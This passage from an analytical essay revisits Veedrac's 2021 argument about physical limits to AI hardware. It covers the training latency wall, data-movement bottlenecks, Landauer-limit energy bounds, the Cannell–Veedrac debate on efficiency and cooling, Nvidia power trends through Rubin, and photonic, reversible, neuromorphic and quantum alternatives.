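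Veedrac's machine was therefore larger than those sites, but no longer outlandish. Its estimated price, which assumed that Cerebras machines would become far cheaper if made in bulk, was too optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that a 10-gigawatt system would cost about $150 billion for the computers and $90 billion for the buildings. At the same rate, 2.3 gigawatts would cost about $55 billion. Veedrac's review responds only "Yeah" to the broader claim that funding could grow enough to buy much more computing.

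### Ten milliseconds, many times over

A delay of 10 milliseconds hardly matters for a finished language model, which could still produce about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Training is more demanding because its steps have to happen in order. Developers feed the network a batch of text, calculate how each parameter should change, and make the changes before starting the next batch. The delay recurs at every step, and adding processors doesn't shorten it.

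Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how large a training run could get before such delays made it impossible. They assume that each layer involves two matrix multiplications on the way forward through the network and two on the way back, and that each of the four costs at least a fixed delay. The condition for finishing on time is then:

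4 × layers × delay × number of steps ≤ training time

The number of steps is the amount of training text divided by the batch size. The amount of text comes from a 2022 rule, which postdates Veedrac's essay, that a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes a model with 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2×10³¹ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall.

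Veedrac's own example doesn't fit under it. A model 1,000 times as large as GPT-3 has 175 trillion parameters and needs 3.5 quadrillion tokens. With 1,000 layers and 10 microseconds per delay, each step spends at least 40 milliseconds waiting. How much that matters depends almost entirely on the batch size:

| Batch size | Basis for the figure | Steps | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | GPT-3 and Falcon-180B | 875 million | 405 days |
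| 63 million tokens | largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 | 56 million | 26 days |
| 1.1 billion tokens | Epoch AI's extrapolation for very large runs | 3.2 million | 1.5 days |

In the first row, delay alone would make the run take more than a year, so Veedrac's calculation was not enough to dismiss the problem. In the last row, the delay is negligible. Developers don't always use huge batches because increasing the batch size eventually stops helping. A batch is a sample of text from which developers estimate the best direction for the next change, and once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little. Researchers disagree about how quickly the largest useful batch grows with the size of a run. Under their most optimistic assumptions, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the wall moves out to 3×10³⁶ operations, a run that would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

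About half of the 9 microseconds is the time a GPU needs for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and most of the rest is network overhead. The speed of light matters little, since light travels 1.8 kilometres through fibre in that time, much further than the distance between neighbouring processors. The delay is therefore a technology limit, in the sense used earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers might cut it tenfold with anything like present technology, which would allow runs 100 times as large. But Epoch AI notes that delay has improved more slowly than any other important measure of GPU hardware since 2017.

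### The limit that comes first

Developers run into limits on how much data their hardware can move long before they reach the latency wall. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its DRAM, so it stays busy only if it uses each number many times, which requires large matrices. Spreading a training run over more GPUs cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, so each GPU spends more of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimated that three-month training runs start to lose efficiency at about 2×10²⁸ operations. Its later figures imply that Grok 4, the largest run known in late 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was only about 40 times the size of that run.

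This limit is softer than the wall because developers can pass it by wasting some hardware. It also depends on batch size. Using a faster rate of batch size growth that other researchers had just measured, Epoch AI found that runs would stay efficient up to about 3×10³⁰ operations. The Decoder reports that another Epoch AI study considered runs of 2×10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the biggest obstacles.

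Delays already slow training in practice. When engineers trained the Apertus language model on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, communication became their main bottleneck once the software was working correctly. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) attributes part of this to many small exchanges, each with a fixed delay, which hurt performance even where the links had spare capacity. Combining them into fewer, larger exchanges helped. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training models over the internet, also reports that delay limited its live run more than bandwidth did. Its team expects the delay to become easier to hide behind computation as models get wider, because each layer then takes longer to compute.

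Processors can be much farther apart if the work is split differently. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run spreads them over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, so the sites need to exchange results only once per step. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. A step lasts about 4.8 seconds, so training would take at most 5% longer. The network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Epoch AI assumes that engineers can keep the processors within each site busy, which is the harder part of the problem.

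### A computer the size of the moon

Veedrac ended the essay with a comparison to the brain. Suppose a signal takes 1/200 of a second to travel between neighbouring neurons. Two phones in space, each simulating a neuron and connected by laser, could be 1,500 kilometres apart and still match that time. The moon's radius is about 1,740 kilometres, so silicon would have to be spread over something the size of the moon before its signals took as long as those between neighbouring neurons.

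The figure of 1/200 appears to come from the essay's statement that neurons fire about 200 times a second on average. A commenter objected that the average for neurons in the cortex is far lower, and linked to an estimate of about 0.16 times a second. The correction is fair but has little bearing on the comparison, which depends on how long a neuron's signal takes to arrive, not on how often the neuron fires. The delay between neighbouring neurons is often nearer a thousandth of a second, which would reduce the distance to 300 kilometres, much smaller than the moon but still far larger than any data centre.

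The comparison is a good answer to the objection that signals would take too long to cross a very large computer. It shows that a machine hundreds of kilometres across could match the brain on this one measure, and brains think despite delays of that length. But it doesn't show that such a machine would be useful for training, where tens of millions of steps may have to run in sequence, or that anyone could power it or pay for it. Veedrac adds in the review that the richest man in the world had since "basically tweeted it as an actual plan". The fibre in Epoch AI's 23-site network is longer than the moon is wide.

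## Energy, heat and other kinds of computer

Veedrac wrote a few sentences on heat, accepting that a tall stack of logic would at some point give off more heat than current methods can remove. Veedrac thought liquid flowing through channels in the chip could carry it away, and added that the ocean makes a good heat sink. An end note lists energy efficiency as one of two subjects Veedrac should have addressed.

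Nearly all the electricity that enters a processor leaves it as heat, so the number of operations a chip performs per joule determines how much power and cooling a computation needs.

### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 either way. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature T that takes this much heat:

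kT ln 2 = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules

At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, one joule could erase about 3.5×10²⁰ bits. Experimenters confirmed the underlying rule, Landauer's principle, in 2012, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014).

No useful computer could run at this limit. A switch keeps its state because an energy barrier separates "on" from "off", and random thermal motion can carry it over a barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one-half and the bit is useless. A barrier of one electronvolt, 56 times as high, lowers it to about 2×10⁻¹⁷. A modern GPU makes roughly 10¹⁹ switches per second, so it needs a barrier at least that high. Switching quickly takes even more energy, because ordinary circuits charge and discharge their transistors abruptly and lose nearly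 all the stored energy, whereas a very slow circuit could in principle recover most of it.

Wires are worse. Sending a signal along a wire means charging it, which uses energy equal to its capacitance times the voltage squared. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, and making them thinner hardly changes that. At 0.7 volts, one signal costs about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, or 34 million times the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical costs for modern chips (CMOS is the standard way of building logic from pairs of n-type and p-type transistors):

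| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ or more | 35,000 or more |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5×10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6×10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5×10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a single 16-bit number from DRAM thus costs over 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it.

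### The argument in the comments

One commenter wrote that hardware was only three orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, which left little efficiency to gain. That estimate looks too low, since even a single logic gate is more than four orders above the limit. But a larger gap doesn't remove the worry, because reliable switches and wires would use up much of it. Veedrac replied that efficiency probably wouldn't improve steadily, as in Moore's law. A few new technologies might bring modest jumps, and a factor of 10 beyond CMOS would extend progress by about a decade.

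Jacob Cannell, the commenter who had wanted to bet against Veedrac, thought energy was already the main constraint on GPU designers. If density doubles but each transistor uses as much energy as before, a chip that can't draw more power has to leave half its transistors idle, which engineers call dark silicon. Cannell said Nvidia could not sell a consumer graphics card that used 3 kilowatts, and that even the RTX 3090's 350 watts had been a big deal.

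Veedrac answered that Cannell was mixing up two limits. A power limit is how much energy a system can get, and a thermal limit is how much heat it can get rid of. A small chip running on a watch battery has little power available but can easily get rid of its heat. Veedrac also argued that top GPUs run well past their most efficient point. Higher clock speeds need higher voltages, so the last bit of speed takes a lot of extra power. Nvidia sells the same chips in laptops, where they use much less power and lose comparatively little speed.

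A designer with more transistors can therefore run each one at a lower voltage and clock speed. If clock speed is proportional to voltage, lowering both by a fifth roughly halves each transistor's power. A chip with twice as many transistors could then do 1.6 times the work for the same power. But four such reductions would take a 0.7-volt chip below 0.3 volts, and Markov puts the practical minimum at around 0.2. Veedrac conceded that the room for such savings "would quickly vanish in the face of exponential trends".

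Nvidia has mostly responded by raising the power its chips draw. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) gives 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100, 1,200 for the B200 and 2,300 for Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia first announced 1,800 watts for Rubin and raised the figure to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip. That fits Veedrac's claim that Nvidia pushes its chips past their efficient point for speed.

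Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 and uses 3.3 times the power, so power per transistor has fallen by only about a fifth. Power per transistor would have fallen much further if Nvidia had left most of the extra transistors idle. Veedrac was right that heat would not stop designers from using more transistors, but Cannell was right that they would not become efficient enough to keep power in check. Veedrac had also expected that, until 2028, shrinking transistors would keep power density from rising much, but power per square millimetre has roughly tripled since the A100.

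They also disagreed about the cost of cooling. Cannell suggested a rule of thumb of one dollar of cooling for each dollar of electricity. Veedrac pointed out that Google claimed to spend about a tenth of that, but Cannell doubted that a data centre full of GPUs could do as well. Veedrac seems to have been right, since MUFG now expects more than 90% of the power in data centres built for Rubin to go to the computers themselves, partly because liquid cooling is more efficient.

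### Cannell's forecast

Cannell gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would perform about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would reach 100 times. In the tenfold gain, a factor of about 2 would come from better transistors and about 5 from better circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which represents each number with fewer bits. Veedrac was more pessimistic, at least if the chip design stayed the same. Even transistor density would not quite grow tenfold in six years on its old trend, and energy per switch improves more slowly.

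Four years later, Veedrac asked the AI model Claude to grade the forecast. Claude estimated that operations per joule had grown about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and extrapolated to roughly 8-fold by 2028. That extrapolation looks too high, since a 2.9-fold gain in four years, continued at the same rate, would give a 5- to 6.5-fold gain by 2028. Veedrac warned that the forecast was hard to grade because so much of the arithmetic on chips had moved to lower precision.

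Nvidia's specifications for Rubin and for the A100 show how much this matters. The table divides each chip's peak speed by its maximum power, taking 400 watts for the A100 and 2,300 for Rubin:

| Comparison | A100, trillion operations per joule | Rubin, trillion operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.78 | 1.7 | 2.2× |
| 8-bit on both | 1.6 | 7.6 | 4.9× |
| 8-bit on the A100, 4-bit on Rubin | 1.6 | 15 | 9.8× |

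The 16-bit gain would be 2.8-fold if Rubin reached the same speed at 1,800 watts. It would be only 1.4-fold if the comparison used the 250-watt version of the A100. The 8-bit row compares integers on the A100 with floating-point numbers on Rubin, because Nvidia has almost abandoned 8-bit integers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin at 0.25 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations per second, fewer than the A100 performs.

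Nvidia now puts most of its effort into low-precision arithmetic. SemiAnalysis found that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit. Since Rubin uses 1.9 times as much power, it performs fewer 16-bit operations per joule than the chip it replaces.

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest test of Cannell's forecast, because Cannell expected most of the gain to come from low-precision circuits. If the trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) continues for two more years, 4.9 would rise to 9.6. The tenfold forecast could therefore prove right or wrong, while the hundredfold one looks unachievable.

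Users can see larger gains than these. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured 5.4 times as much work per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on the previous generation when running the language model DeepSeek R1. They compared whole racks, so their figure also reflects better memory, networking and software.

### How much further ordinary chips could go

Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations per joule that CMOS could ever achieve. They add the energy spent on switching transistors to the energy spent on charging wires:

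energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They ignore leakage, because modern transistors leak so little. For everything else they choose a range of values that a fully developed technology might reach:

| Quantity | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
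| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of them active, up to one with heavy overheads |
| Wire capacitance | 0.02 to 0.2 pF/mm | Today's value and a tenth of it |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the smallest plausible transistor spacing |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Lowest practical value and the industry roadmap's projection |

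With values from the middle of each range, switching and wiring each use about 5×10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations of values and got a geometric mean of 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule.

That figure is for 4-bit numbers, while their baseline, the H100, performs 1.4×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, they assumed that the energy an operation uses grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. This gives a limit of 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. Real chips don't follow this rule exactly, since Rubin is about 9 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. The limit is about 170 times Rubin's figure at 16 bits and 310 times at 4 bits.

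The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. In their summary, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Their wire lengths are also optimistic, because they assume that nearly all data stay within the arithmetic circuits, with no energy-intensive transfers to or from DRAM. Even so, they calculate that a year of the world's energy could power a training run about 10 billion times as large as GPT-4's. That supports Veedrac's view that physics is a long way from limiting AI systems, although nobody could use that much energy on a single system.

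Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives about two orders of magnitude of improvement for the current kind of chip, but this number comes from Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. The paper also makes its own estimate of about six orders of magnitude for technology that approaches the Landauer limit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3×10²⁰ erasures per joule, that allows 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today.

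The calculation is correct, but it assumes a circuit that erases almost no bits unnecessarily, and it leaves no margin for errors. If erasing each bit took one electronvolt, the six and a half orders of magnitude would shrink to fewer than five. Forethought presents the result as a rough research note, and it is best read as an upper limit.

### Cooling a hundred layers

Veedrac's 100-layer block would have 2,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a 2021 GPU. Veedrac didn't work out how much heat that would produce, but as a rough estimate, a 250-watt GPU with 2,000 times the transistors in the same area would draw 500 kilowatts if each transistor were as active as before and used as much energy. If efficiency improved 200-fold, which is about the most that Ho and colleagues expect from CMOS, it would draw 2.5 kilowatts.

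The second figure is close to what manufacturers already cool. Rubin gives off 2.3 kilowatts from about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, with liquid running through a plate on top of the chip. The stack would produce slightly more from half the area. Nvidia also lets the liquid enter warm, at 45°C.

The first figure is impractical by comparison. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* gives the power of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs as 190 to 230 kilowatts, so this one chip would need as much power as two racks. Veedrac's channels would help, since they remove heat from inside the stack as well as from its surface. But if the water warmed by 40°C, carrying off 500 kilowatts would take 3 litres per second, flowing through a block with a total volume of 3.6 millilitres.

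Veedrac could reply that nobody would run the stack this way. AI chips need a lot of memory, most of which sits idle at any moment. If nine-tenths of the transistors were idle memory, the power would fall to 50 kilowatts. Running the active transistors at a quarter of the speed and half the voltage would reduce it to about 3 kilowatts. Stacking also puts memory closer to the arithmetic, which saves some of the energy spent on long wires. These are good answers to the heat problem, but the chip would then do only about 50 times the work of the original GPU with 2,000 times the transistors.

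### Computers that work differently

The estimate of about 200-fold applies only to conventional electronics, and several other kinds of computer could avoid some of its assumptions.

Photonic computers use light, which can travel without charging a wire. In the end note, Veedrac also regretted leaving out this subject, particularly the use of light to multiply matrices. Veedrac was undecided about it in 2021 and wrote four years later that optical technology was "taking its time". The technology has progressed furthest in carrying data. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's Spectrum-X network switch, which has optical connections built in beside the chip, is in full production. Rubin still does its arithmetic electronically. One obstacle to photonic computing is size, since the light used has a wavelength of about a micrometre, many times the distance between transistors.

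Reversible computers would avoid the Landauer limit itself. They keep enough information to run every step backwards, so they never have to erase a bit, and they move charge gently enough to recover most of its energy. Markov describes reversible superconducting circuits, running at 4 kelvins, that give off less energy than the Landauer limit, but they apparently don't scale to large sizes. Cannell added that a reversible computer has to store its intermediate results and is sensitive to noise, and that correcting the errors that build up means erasing bits after all. Veedrac's essay doesn't discuss reversible computing, though it offers the most room for improvement of any of these alternatives. Cannell thought that almost nobody was working on it.

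Brain-like, or neuromorphic, computers would save energy by keeping memory where the calculation happens. Cannell's later essay *Brain Efficiency* shows how much this could matter. A network as large as the brain might have 10¹⁵ bits of stored connection strengths. Moving them 3 centimetres to a processor would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain runs on about 10 watts, largely because each synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it. Cannell thought brain-like chips might eventually be about 10 times as efficient as the brain, but would not run current neural networks well. Rubin's main memory is still in separate stacks beside the processor.

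Cannell's essay also argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a computer of its size, and that GPUs are within one or two orders of magnitude of theirs. If so, matching the brain would use up most of the remaining room for hardware improvement. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the energy analysis. One of its objections is that a circuit doesn't necessarily have to lose the full energy of the barrier that keeps a bit reliable each time it erases the bit, even though that barrier must be high.

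Veedrac called Cannell's essay technically excellent but thought it "overstates the domain it applies to". That seems fair. Cannell's figure for GPUs roughly agrees with the independent estimate by Ho and colleagues, but both estimates are for irreversible electronics. We can also infer little from a limit on what 10 watts can do about a data centre that uses a hundred million watts.

Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps, but they don't make ordinary arithmetic more efficient, and Markov notes that they are no faster at common tasks such as sorting. Veedrac worried about them in 2021 because their algorithms seemed relevant to search, a basic part of many AI methods, and because new abilities might arrive suddenly. By the later review, Veedrac thought they were still some way from practical and mattered less to the likely course of AI.
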